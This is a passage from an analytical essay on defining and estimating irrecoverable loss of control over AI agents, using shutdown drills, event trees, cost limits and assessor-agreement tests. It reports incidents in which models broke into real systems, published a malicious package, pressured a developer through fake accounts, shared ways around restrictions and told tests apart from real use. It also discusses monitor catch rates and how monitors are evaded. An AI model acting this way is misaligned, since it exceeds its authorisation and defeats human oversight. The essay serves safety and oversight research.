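**An ongoing shutdown attempt counts as unresolved until the time limit passes.** Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order at any time in the first 60 days. Assessors using a 30-day limit might therefore reach a verdict before the company had gone to court.

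The rule still works here because assessors judge whether the agent is contained, not whether the order was lawful. If the court struck down the order on day 75 and the company restarted the agent under effective limits, the recovery would stand. If the agent escaped again, assessors would record a relapse. They can record a loss before day 30 if no available response could finish in time.

Counterfactual definitions measure T from the start of an attempt, so a company could keep a case unresolved for years by starting a new, half-hearted attempt every month. To prevent this, the rule should add that later attempts do not extend the deadline of the first.

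**A lawful refusal is recorded separately from a failure.** In the four-response case, the court-ordered facility shutdowns work half the time. Suppose the court refuses the order in a tenth of cases, and in another four-tenths it gives the order but the shutdowns fail. The 0.245 probability of irrecoverable loss under a 30-day limit then consists of 0.049 from refusals (0.49 × 0.1) and 0.196 from failures (0.49 × 0.4). The time-bounded total does not change, because the agent is running either way. The counterfactual figure lies between 0.196 and 0.245, depending on how many of the refused shutdowns would have worked. Better engineering would reduce the failures, but reducing the refusals would take better evidence or a different law.

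A refusal should qualify only if the person refusing had the legal right to refuse and the system had not deceived them. A government could abuse the rule by making every refusal lawful, so refusals have to stay in the published total.

Each verdict specifies the group whose attempt was scored. With a 30-day limit, the probability that control is still lost is 0.49 if the group consists only of the developer, the deployer and the cloud provider, and 0.245 if it also includes the courts and data-centre operators. If the data centres are in a country that will not enforce a US order, the probability is 0.49 even for the larger group. An official who reads only that control is "irrecoverable" might give up or choose the most destructive option, but one who reads "irrecoverable by the developer" knows to call the data centre.

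## Estimating the event before it happens

Every probability in the four-response case is invented. An analyst can draw on five kinds of evidence to estimate real probabilities before an agent escapes, and each kind suits some definitions better than others.

| Evidence | What it supplies | Definition it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Timed shutdown drills | How often and how fast a response works | Time limit |
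| Costed response plans | The price of each response | Cost limit |
| Capability tests | What an agent could do to resist | Counterfactual |
| Incident records | Delays in noticing and stopping real systems | Time limit |
| Expert judgement | Guesses about responses nobody can try out | All three, weakly |

### What a run of successful drills proves

In a shutdown drill, responders carry out a real response on a system that hasn't escaped, while someone times them. Even if a developer runs 60 drills and all succeed within the time limit, the failure rate may still be well above zero. A shutdown procedure that fails once in 100 attempts would pass all 60 drills more often than not.

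If each drill fails independently with probability f, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − f)^60, which equals 0.05 when f is 0.049. With any higher failure rate, such a run would happen less than one time in twenty, so 4.9% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives almost the same answer, 5%. One failure among the 60 would raise the bound to 7.7%, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 drills without a failure.

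The holding period makes such numbers slow to collect. If each drill had to last 30 days to show that the agent stayed contained, 60 drills in a row would take almost five years. Most developers will test only the switch-off, so they will need a separate estimate of how often agents come back after being switched off.

Drills can also measure the wrong probability. Estimating the four-response case requires the chance that a shutdown works after revoking access has failed, but an ordinary drill starts with an agent that has no hidden credentials. Responders could estimate that chance better by giving the agent spare credentials without telling the shutdown team.

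A developer can rehearse revoking access and shutting down its own model, the only two responses that fit within a 7-day limit. A 30-day limit also depends on courts and data-centre operators. A 90-day limit also depends on a network disconnection costing $50 billion, which nobody will practise because it is too disruptive.

### When an agent can tell a drill from an emergency

The 4.9% bound applies to a real emergency only if the agent behaves as it did in the drills. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it behaves differently and that the shutdown then fails. The upper estimate of the failure rate becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.049, or about 0.24. Running 6,000 successful drills instead of 60 would lower that estimate only to 0.20.

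Recent incidents give some reason to worry about this difference. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that versions of its model Claude had broken into real organisations' computers during security exercises. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. In one case Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

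In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, in which it simulated parts of that situation and tested newer models. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or just be better at recognising tests. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

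During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation.

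An agent can also mistake reality for a test. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time, the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised a real system in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It continued while repeatedly calling the internet a simulation. So an agent with no plan to deceive anyone might still behave worse in an emergency than in a drill, because it believes that nothing it does will matter.

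Developers could reduce the problem by interrupting agents without warning during ordinary work and comparing the success rate with that of announced drills. If the two rates were close, they could lower the 20% in the example above. But even unannounced interruptions would mostly test agents that were following instructions.

### Putting prices on responses

A costed response plan lists what each response would require and who would pay for it. Some of the expense can be measured without the agent, because closing a data centre for a day costs its customers about the same whether or not the agent is there. An analyst could close one site for a day, find that it cost $2 million, and estimate $300 million for closing ten sites for 15 days. That estimate would probably be too low, because customers can move their work elsewhere when one site closes but may have nowhere to move it when ten do.

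Large errors in the cost estimate can have little effect on the probability of irrecoverable loss if the cost limit is well chosen. Suppose the best estimate for the court-ordered facility shutdowns is $300 million, with a 90% range from $67 million to $1.34 billion, a factor of 20. If the uncertainty is lognormal, there is about a 10% chance that the shutdowns would exceed a $1 billion limit. Accounting for that chance raises the probability of irrecoverable loss from 0.245 to about 0.27. With a $400 million limit, the chance of exceeding it is 39%, and the probability of irrecoverable loss rises to 0.34.

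A response plan does not establish how likely the response is to work. Someone may know exactly what disconnecting a network would cost and still have no idea whether it would contain the agent.

### What capability tests leave open

Capability tests can show whether a model is able to do things that would make it hard to stop, such as copying itself or hiding from monitors. These tests matter most to a counterfactual definition, which depends on how the system would react to an attempt to stop it.

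Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that benchmarks, evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that copies itself in a test has that ability, but one that doesn't may still have it, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Analysts can therefore use a test to raise their estimate of the danger with more confidence than they can use one to lower it.

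METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to use evidence about capabilities to judge whether people can keep control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning that they run without their developer's authorisation. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), the main finding is that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones. On that evidence, people might have lost control of an agent in early 2026 but would probably have regained it. This judgement applies only to the models of that period and may not hold for better ones.

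The summary also gives a catch rate of more than 80% for monitors in artificial scenarios. If an agent needed to take five separate forbidden steps, and a monitor had an independent 80% chance of catching each, the agent would avoid being caught about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵). But if the monitor always missed one kind of behaviour, and the agent used it for all five steps, the agent would never be caught. The catch rate alone doesn't show which case applies.

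### Real incidents: slow to notice, little evidence on stopping

The Anthropic incidents are most useful as evidence of how long intrusions can go unnoticed. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

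The first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The earliest of the first three incidents therefore went unnoticed for about three months, and the fourth for at least six. A 90-day limit starting at the loss of control would have run out before anyone knew about the January incident.

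These cases provide very little evidence about how long it takes to stop an agent. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Mythos 5 run ended when its session timed out, while the model was preparing another malicious package. Another model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. PyPI's security systems removed the first package within about an hour, but that contained one effect of the agent's actions and didn't stop the agent.

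A case at OpenAI is more useful because people did intervene. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites OpenAI's account, in which a monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Most of the delay came after the review had begun. Rein warns that today's agents are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, so detection times from these cases may be too optimistic for later incidents.

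Anthropic also measured whether an instruction would have stopped Mythos 5. Researchers replayed the transcript from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were allowed. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An analyst who tested only the first condition would badly overestimate how long one warning remains effective.

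Even the cause of an incident can be uncertain. In July, Anthropic described the three cases as closer to operational failures than model failures, partly because Claude's reasoning referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and that the cases involved two recurring forms of misalignment. An analyst who relied on the July account might have expected better network isolation to solve most of the problem.

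Four incidents provide little evidence about rare, irrecoverable losses of control. If all four count as recovered, the 95% upper bound on the share of losses that are irrecoverable is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. Counting the seven runs separately would lower the bound to 35%, but four of them were attacks on the same company in the same exercise, so they were hardly independent. Both bounds also assume that future losses will resemble these, in which each agent acted alone and did not try to hide.

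### Event trees and shared causes

An event tree combines evidence about separate responses. It starts with one event, here the alarm, and splits at each response into a branch where the response works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its end. In the four-response case, the path on which facility shutdowns contain the agent has a probability of 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.245.

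| Where the path ends | Probability | Time from alarm | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking access works | 0.300 | 6 hours | $1 million |
| Developer or deployer shuts it down | 0.210 | 2 days | $11 million |
| Facility shutdowns work | 0.245 | 14 days | $311 million |
| Network disconnection works | 0.147 | 60 days | $50.311 billion |
| Nothing works | 0.098 | No recovery | $50.311 billion |

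The probability of irrecoverable loss under a given limit is the sum of the probabilities in the rows that miss that limit. For 30 days or $1 billion, it is 0.147 + 0.098 = 0.245. The same tree can therefore be used for both types of definition, and changing the limit requires no new estimates.

The tree leaves out anything that could defeat every response at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has secretly taken over the systems that all the responders use to communicate, so that nothing they try will work. If the tree's figures apply to the other 90% of cases, the chance that nobody ever regains control is

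0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.098 = 0.188.

Adding a 10% chance of a shared cause nearly doubles the result, from 0.098 to about 0.19. The effect is smaller for a short limit, and the 7-day figure rises only from 0.49 to 0.54, because many losses would last longer than a week anyway. Improving the four responses cannot bring the probability below 0.10 unless somebody also deals with the shared cause.

The possible shared cause also affects forecasts made during the emergency. Once the first three responses have failed, the chance that it is present rises from 10% to 31%, because it makes those failures more likely. The chance that the network disconnection will work falls from 60% to 41%, which is relevant to a government deciding on day 14 whether to spend $50 billion.

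The 10% must be separate from any dependence already included in the tree's chances of success. If an analyst has already lowered those chances to allow for compromised communications, applying the 10% as well would count the same danger twice.

The PyPI incident includes a small real example of two safeguards failing from a shared cause. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, the live blocking monitors caught them reliably, but a set of monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's argument that its surroundings were simulated caused both its own restraint and those monitors to fail. An event tree that treated the two safeguards as independent would have been wrong about that run.

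Another objection to event trees is that methods built around component failures don't suit AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue that event trees need a clear triggering event, but people may lose control gradually through interactions among working parts. They also argue that numerical estimates of loss of control fail at every stage, because analysts have no agreed way to divide the paths into steps, no past catastrophe from which to take a rate, and no mature tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave.

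Their objection is strongest for estimates of how often control will be lost. A tree that starts at the alarm takes the alarm as its triggering event, and its steps come from a response plan. But the plan still needs people who can carry it out. Carlucci and colleagues examined public documents from AI developers and found no named person or body with authority to pause or restrict an internal deployment, although someone may hold that authority privately. An analyst who can't find out who would shut the system down should not give that step a high chance of success.

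### Two attempts to quantify the risk

Wisakanto and colleagues propose adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the family of techniques that produced core damage frequencies for reactors. Assessors start from properties of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how these could lead to harm to people, society or the natural world. The end state is therefore harm, which may occur well after people lose control.

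The inputs are test results, models of how harm could spread, and expert estimates, with the assumptions written down. The output is a report card of risk levels. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, because data on rare and unprecedented events cannot support exact probabilities. They contrast AI with engineered systems whose parts have known failure rates. Aviation standards can require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone could not show this, because it would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers therefore have to calculate the probability from what they know about the parts. Modern AI models do not divide into parts that allow such a calculation.

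Broad bands reflect the uncertainty in the evidence, but they can hide differences that matter to a definition. A band from 0.1 to 1 would include the four-response results for both a 7-day limit (0.49) and a 30-day limit (0.245). The 90-day result (0.098) would fall just below the band, but a 10% shared cause would move it inside. Assessors would do better to record the calculation steps as well as the final band.

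A bowtie study posted in June 2026 estimates a 12.8% chance of human loss of control over advanced AI by 2070. A bowtie is a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left might prevent the event, and barriers on the right might limit the damage. The study's central event is "loss of human control over advanced AI with autonomous strategic agency", and its definition sets no limit on the time or cost of recovery.

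The study includes six threats. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. Its starting probability is 0.20, and the three barriers against it fail with probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. Multiplying these four probabilities gives 0.027. The six threats together come to about 0.124. A simulation that varied every input within a range produced the median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

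That interval is far too narrow. The simulation varied each input independently, so errors in one direction mostly cancelled errors in the other. If the experts behind the inputs were all too optimistic, or all too pessimistic, the errors would not cancel. Setting every input to the bottom of the study's range gives about 4%, and setting them all to the top gives about 30%. The study's sensitivity analysis found that changing only the six starting probabilities moves the result to 8.2% or 17.9%.

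The study's inputs are based mostly on opinion. For many of the barriers, the figure was inferred and appears in no source, according to the notes. The failure rate for containing an AI system draws partly on a game in which a person plays the AI and tries to talk a human guard into letting it out. None of the failure rates come from shutdown drills. The study presents its result's agreement with expert estimates as reassuring, but much of its input came from the same literature, so the agreement is weak evidence that the result is right.

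The estimate also includes people using an obedient AI system as a weapon, which is not a loss of control because the system does what its user asks. This is one of the six threats and contributes about a fifth of the total. Without it, the starting figures give about 10% instead of 12.4%.

On the right side of the bowtie diagram, the barriers against human disempowerment or extinction are emergency shutdown, isolation and international enforcement. The chance that all three fail is 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50, or about 0.23, which would imply roughly a 3% chance of that outcome by 2070. The calculated chance of another consequence, the irreversible adoption of non-human values, is about 5%. An analyst might want to count either one as the irrecoverable loss, and the study gives no rule for choosing between them.

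The study wrongly describes an average severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale as the severity to expect if people lose control, and infers that the barriers would catch most of the harm. Its formula has already multiplied severity by the 12.8% chance that control is lost, so the score is low mostly because control is unlikely to be lost. Dividing by 12.8% gives more than 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences.

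### A low-risk claim and the evidence for it

A developer may publish a verbal judgement instead of a number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low.

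In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

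A method's finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would often miss a high risk. For example, an analyst might start with a 20% probability that the risk is high, then use a method that reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. After a report of "low", the analyst's probability should fall only to about 16%. If the method reported "low" just 10% of the time when the risk was high, the probability should fall to about 3%.

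Their reason for agreeing also limits how far the judgement extends. Limited capabilities make a loss of control less likely to begin and might make an escaped agent easier to stop, but neither point is evidence that anyone has a working plan for regaining control of a more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

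### Which type is easiest to estimate

Loss of control is easiest to estimate beforehand when its definition sets a time limit. Every drill or incident provides a time that forecasters can use to correct their estimates, even an incident in which nobody tries to stop the agent. This advantage is greatest for limits of a few days, because developers can practise the responses that fit within them. For limits of several months, the estimate depends on responses nobody has tried and on whether governments would order them.

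Resource-bounded definitions come second. Applying them requires the same chances of success plus a price for each response, but incident records seldom show what a shutdown cost everyone affected. A rough price is often enough, though. In the earlier example, a factor-of-20 range in price added only about 0.02 to the probability under a $1 billion limit.

Counterfactual definitions are the hardest to apply in advance. An analyst would have to forecast whether the agent could talk officials out of acting in a real emergency, and whether a refusal to act was the officials' own decision. In the example of the reluctant government, the reason for the refusal alone more than doubled the counterfactual figure but left the 90-day figure unchanged. Drills can't settle these questions, because participants are told to try to regain control and politics does not interfere, and neither can incidents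 in which nobody tries.

Two kinds of evidence could move counterfactual definitions up the ranking. One is a long series of unannounced interruptions, across several generations of models, that produce the same results as announced drills. The other is experiments that measure how many refusals an agent causes by comparing officials' shutdown decisions with and without its interference. If it also proved hard to predict whether officials would order a shutdown that would work, a counterfactual estimate could become more reliable than a time-bounded one.

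Resource-bounded definitions would rank last if the costs of real facility shutdowns varied by much more than a factor of 20. Time-bounded definitions would lose much of their advantage if agents learned to erase their logs, because nobody could then confidently date the alarm or the recovery.

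## Writing the definition and testing it on cases

Nobody can apply a definition until every choice in it has a value. The four definitions below share these settings.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| System | The agent that acted beyond its limits, every copy of it, and any system those copies build |
| Named people | The developer, the operator, data-centre and network companies, and US courts and officials |
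| Containment | At most ten running copies can reach computers outside a listed set of facilities, using no more computing power than ten home computers, and their number does not grow |
| Alarm | The first report of what the system did, if it later proves correct, even if it blames someone else |
| Holding period | 30 days, leaving out days under emergency measures |
| Available response | Lawful, known to the named people, involving no payment to the system, and unlikely to kill more than 100 people |
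| Cost | What the response costs everyone, in 2026 prices, without the damage the agent does |

With these settings, the definitions are short:

- **Time-bounded.** Control is irrecoverable if the system is not contained within 90 days of the alarm.
- **Resource-bounded.** Control is irrecoverable if containing the system costs more than $1 billion from the alarm onwards, or if no available response could contain it for that sum.
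- **Counterfactual.** Control is irrecoverable if the named people, all willing to try at the outset, would have less than a 5% chance of containing the system within 90 days of starting, with the system free to react. Assessors judge this as soon as they can after the alarm and again every 90 days.
- **Combined.** Control is irrecoverable if the system is still uncontained 90 days after the alarm and, on that day, willing people would have less than a 5% chance of containing it within another 90 days and for at most another $1 billion.

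### "And" or "or"

The combined definition uses "and" twice, with opposite effects. The first joins two conditions for calling a loss irrecoverable, so fewer losses count. If it were "or", every loss that lasted 90 days would count, including one that a phone call could end.

The second "and" joins the limits on a recovery, so more cases count as irrecoverable, because a response has to meet both limits. People could remove the agent cheaply in two years, or in an hour for $40 billion, but neither response meets both limits, so control of it is irrecoverable. It would be recoverable if a response had to meet only one. The phrase "irrecoverable within 90 days and $1 billion" could be read either way, so drafters should state the limits as conditions on recovery.

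A definition that combines the limits excludes losses that last only because somebody refuses to act, and it includes systems that people could switch off only at enormous expense. But assessors have to judge the outcome, the expense and the chance of success. If two assessors agreed on each judgement 90% of the time, and these agreements were independent of one another, they would agree on all three only 73% of the time. They also can't give a final verdict until day 90.

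### Eight cases

The table shows whether each loss is irrecoverable. The cost-bounded verdict has no fixed date, so its column gives the eventual verdict, while the other columns give the first.

| Case | Time | Cost | Counterfactual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stop button fails for 20 minutes while an agent breaks into other computers, then works | No | No | No | No |
| A rogue agent runs in one known data centre, which shuts it down on day 120, after a long court case, for $30 million | Yes | No | No | No |
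| 200 copies survive on home computers that nobody can find at any price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer publishes a model's weights, and thousands of users run copies that they can close | No | No | No | No |
| An operator could contain its agent in a day for $5 million but refuses, and nobody intervenes | Yes | Undecided | No | No |
| A payments system moves money without permission; halting it takes an hour, but 30 days without it would cost $60 billion, so nobody does | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
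| Within two days, an agent seizes the networks and power supplies that every response needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers know how to write a program that will remove an agent, but it takes them two years and $200 million | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The case of the known data centre counts as irrecoverable loss of control only under the time limit, because the court was slow. The shutdown itself was cheap, and a group of willing people could have carried it out at any point. The case of the refusing operator divides the definitions in a similar way, except that it is never settled under the cost limit because nobody spends the money.

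The counterfactual and combined tests give different verdicts only for the payments system. People could halt it at any time, so it counts as recoverable under a counterfactual test with no cost limit. It does not count as recoverable under the combined test, which takes the $60 billion cost into account.

The two-year recovery is the most awkward case. Most people would say afterwards that control had been recoverable all along, but only the cost limit classifies it that way. A three-year time limit would too, but then it could take three years to classify any loss as irrecoverable.

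All four definitions classify the quick takeover as irrecoverable, but at different times. Assessors could reach a verdict under the counterfactual definition in the first week. The time-bounded and combined definitions don't give a final verdict until day 90, when the takeover may have left no one able to publish it.

The surviving copies count in every column only because the settings allow no more than ten.

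### Moving the limits

Some of these verdicts depend on where the limits are set. Raising T to 150 days would make the known data centre count as a recovery under the time limit. Raising B to $100 billion would change the verdict on the payments system to "No" under the combined definition, because people could then afford to halt it. Under the cost limit, the verdict would become "Undecided", because nobody spends the money.

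The effect on probabilities can be much larger. In the four-response case, suppose again that a government would order the $50 billion network disconnection only one time in five, and that it would still work 60% of the time if ordered on day 90. The combined definition then gives these results:

| T | B | p | Chance of irrecoverable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $1 billion | 0.05 | 0.216 |
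| 30 days | $1 billion | 0.05 | 0.245 |
| 90 days | $100 billion | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 90 days | $100 billion | 0.75 | 0.216 |

Raising B to $100 billion cuts the probability by a factor of eleven. With the lower limit, the disconnection is too expensive to consider, so every loss that lasts 90 days counts. With the higher limit, a disconnection that has not been tried is an available response, and its 60% chance of success is well above the 5% threshold. The only losses that still count are those in which the government ordered the disconnection and it failed (0.245 × 0.2 × 0.4). Raising p to 0.75 makes the others count again, because 60% is now below the threshold. An analyst who publishes one figure from this definition should also publish the figures for nearby values of B and p.

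### Measuring agreement between assessors

To find out whether a definition is clear, researchers can ask two assessors to judge the same 40 written cases separately. Suppose the verdicts on "irrecoverable" come out like this:

| | Second assessor: yes | Second assessor: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: yes | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| First assessor: no | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 40 |

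They agree on 30 cases, or 75%. But two people who said "yes" to 17 cases each at random would also agree fairly often. They would both say yes with probability (17/40)² and both say no with probability (23/40)², which add up to about 0.511. Cohen's kappa measures how far the assessors got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

κ = (0.75 − 0.511)/(1 − 0.511) ≈ 0.49.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Whether 0.49 is good enough depends on the scale. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, sets out two common ones, and 0.49 is "moderate" on one and "weak" on the other. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only forty cases. With the standard-error formula in *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*,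 a study of infant hearing tests, the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.76.

Kappa can also be low when assessors hardly ever disagree. On one item in *Development, inter-rater reliability and feasibility of a checklist to assess implementation (Ch-IMP)*, two raters agreed 89% of the time but had a kappa of 0.46. This happens when nearly every case gets the same answer, because raters would then often agree by chance. Irrecoverable losses should be rare, so a random sample of real incidents would have this problem, and a test set therefore needs plenty of invented cases near the borderline.

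When agreement is low, the drafters need to find the clause responsible. Assessors can note which clause decided each verdict, which may reveal one main source for the ten disagreements, such as whether officials who were afraid to act "could" have acted. If a clearer rule settled seven of them, four as "yes" and three as "no", kappa would rise to about 0.85. If the assessors disagree about facts instead, such as how many copies were running, redrafting the definition won't help, and the case descriptions need more detail.

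Two studies of AI systems have used this kind of revision. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters classified the causes of about a fifth of 156 service failures, discussed their disagreements and refined the rules. In a later check on 31 incidents, kappa was 0.89. Agreement on loss of control will probably be lower, because an inability to regain control is harder to recognise than a cause such as a hardware fault. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) used a second, blind reading of every incident, which included judging whether a safe stop had been possible, and tightened the rules wherever the two readings differed.

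The revised definition needs testing on new cases. If the assessors reuse the first 40, they will agree partly because they remember arguing about them.

### Public forecasting questions

Forecasting sites have long written rules for similar events because they need a way to settle bets. On Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, anyone can write a question. The rules show which parts of a definition of loss of control over AI are easy to count and which are not.

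Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown* covered events up to the end of 2024 and resolved "No". It required "concrete steps" with a plausible chance of preventing a shutdown in the real world, and excluded pleading chatbots and experiments designed to provoke resistance. The question's creator promised to use "my best judgement" and gave examples of what would and would not count. The examples probably helped more than the definitions. The rules still do not settle cases such as an agent that disables a real off switch while believing it is in a simulation. The agent would have acted in the real world, but it is unclear whether that would count as resistance.

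The least usable wording is in Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which requires over $100 million in damages in 2026. A system counts as out of control if, among other things, it operates "in ways not intended by its developers", which includes ordinary bugs. Yet a system "operating as designed (even if harmful)" doesn't count, and the damage must be directly attributable to the uncontrolled behaviour. If an agent crashed a market and frightened traders did most of the selling, no one could tell how much of the loss the agent caused. The incident also has to be publicly documented by 31 December 2026. Anthropic took at least six months to find its January incident, so with a similar delay, an incident after June could be found too late to count.

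Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* is much more precise. It requires an AI system to copy itself onto at least 50 devices, at least ten of them belonging to a different owner, and at least one copy must itself have made copies. Investigators could count all of that. The condition that the spread "must not rely on continued human control" is harder to verify, because a hidden operator may be sending signals that nobody has traced. The question also measures only spread, so an agent that met these conditions would resolve it "Yes" even if a single update would remove it.

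A clearly worded question can also count the wrong thing. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* resolves "Yes" if developers "have attempted" to disable a system after it showed power-seeking behaviour, which could be as minor as opening a bank account. It resolves "Yes" whether or not the shutdown works, and "No" if the system persuades its developers not to try. Manifold's *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated* only requires an agent to send out data without human approval, although the title suggests that the agent must copy itself to another machine.

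Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* sets exact thresholds, such as AI systems locking 1% of a country's people out of their money for a year. One reader objected that this was far from what most people would understand by disempowerment. The threshold also applies whether or not a bank could unfreeze the accounts tomorrow.

That question comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study that turned experts' worries into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters rated how much the answers would change their estimates of extinction risk. Of the study's questions that were compared with popular ones from forecasting sites, the most informative was also among the hardest to judge. A yes answer requires AI systems to cause over a million deaths that no human in control intended,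 followed by a weak global response. The response counts as weak if a panel of experts decides that it reduced the chance of a similar incident within three years by less than 10%.

The "10%" could mean a proportional reduction or a reduction in percentage points. If the response cut that chance from 8% to 4%, it halved the risk, so it was adequate on the first reading. On the second reading it was inadequate because it removed only four percentage points, and no response could have been adequate because there were only eight to remove. A drafter who uses p in a definition should say that it is a probability and not a proportional change.

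Even a careful rule needs someone to interpret it. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes a bet on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics on stage but had no microphone. The betting site Polymarket ruled that this was a performance, while its rival Kalshi interpreted its own terms more conservatively. The assessors in that case had all seen the same event on television, whereas those assessing a rogue agent may not even have the same logs.

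### Who gives the verdict, and how to reverse it

The developer usually holds the best evidence but also has the most to lose from a finding that control was lost. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes how outside researchers found that AI agents had been using an obscure German wiki to share answers and ways to get around their restrictions. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and said it was still working out when and how to share such cases. An outsider who has to wait for the developer's account can't reliably tell when the alarm was raised.

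A panel of three assessors would be better, with none from the developer or from groups campaigning about AI. The panel should have a legal right to the logs. Each assessor should write down a verdict before they confer, and the panel should publish any dissent. Voluntary access is improving. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, six METR researchers are to get access at Anthropic roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, though Anthropic can still require redactions. A panel ruling on irrecoverable loss should not let the developer redact its verdict.

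Outsiders can still give provisional verdicts from public evidence. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology placed recent incidents at Level 2 on its loss-of-control scale and listed questions whose answers would allow a clearer assessment. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) scored reports of AI misbehaviour from public posts and counted those with at least 5 points out of 9, a threshold that allows for partial evidence. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* is stricter. It gives no verdict on the steps of an evaluation from press or blog coverage alone, and it records unsettled answers as "not determined". A count of irrecoverable losses should also have that category, so that three confirmed losses and two undetermined cases are reported as "three to five".

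If the panel withdraws a provisional verdict because somebody has found a new response or the alarm has proved false, it should keep the withdrawn verdict on record. Under a counterfactual definition with a 5% threshold, the verdict could reverse repeatedly as the estimated chance of recovery moved between 4% and 6%. To prevent this, the panel could call a loss irrecoverable below 5% but reverse that verdict only above 10%. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead to "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of loss of control in general, and a verdict that changed every quarter would have the same effect.

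A final verdict should change only if it was wrong about the facts on the day it describes. In the two-year case, the eventual recovery doesn't change the fact that nobody could contain the agent within the first 90 days, so the panel adds the recovery date and keeps the verdict. If the panel later learned that the operator had a working removal program on day 90 and had kept it secret, the counterfactual and combined verdicts would change to "No", but the time-bounded verdict would stay the same.

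### How a developer could game each definition

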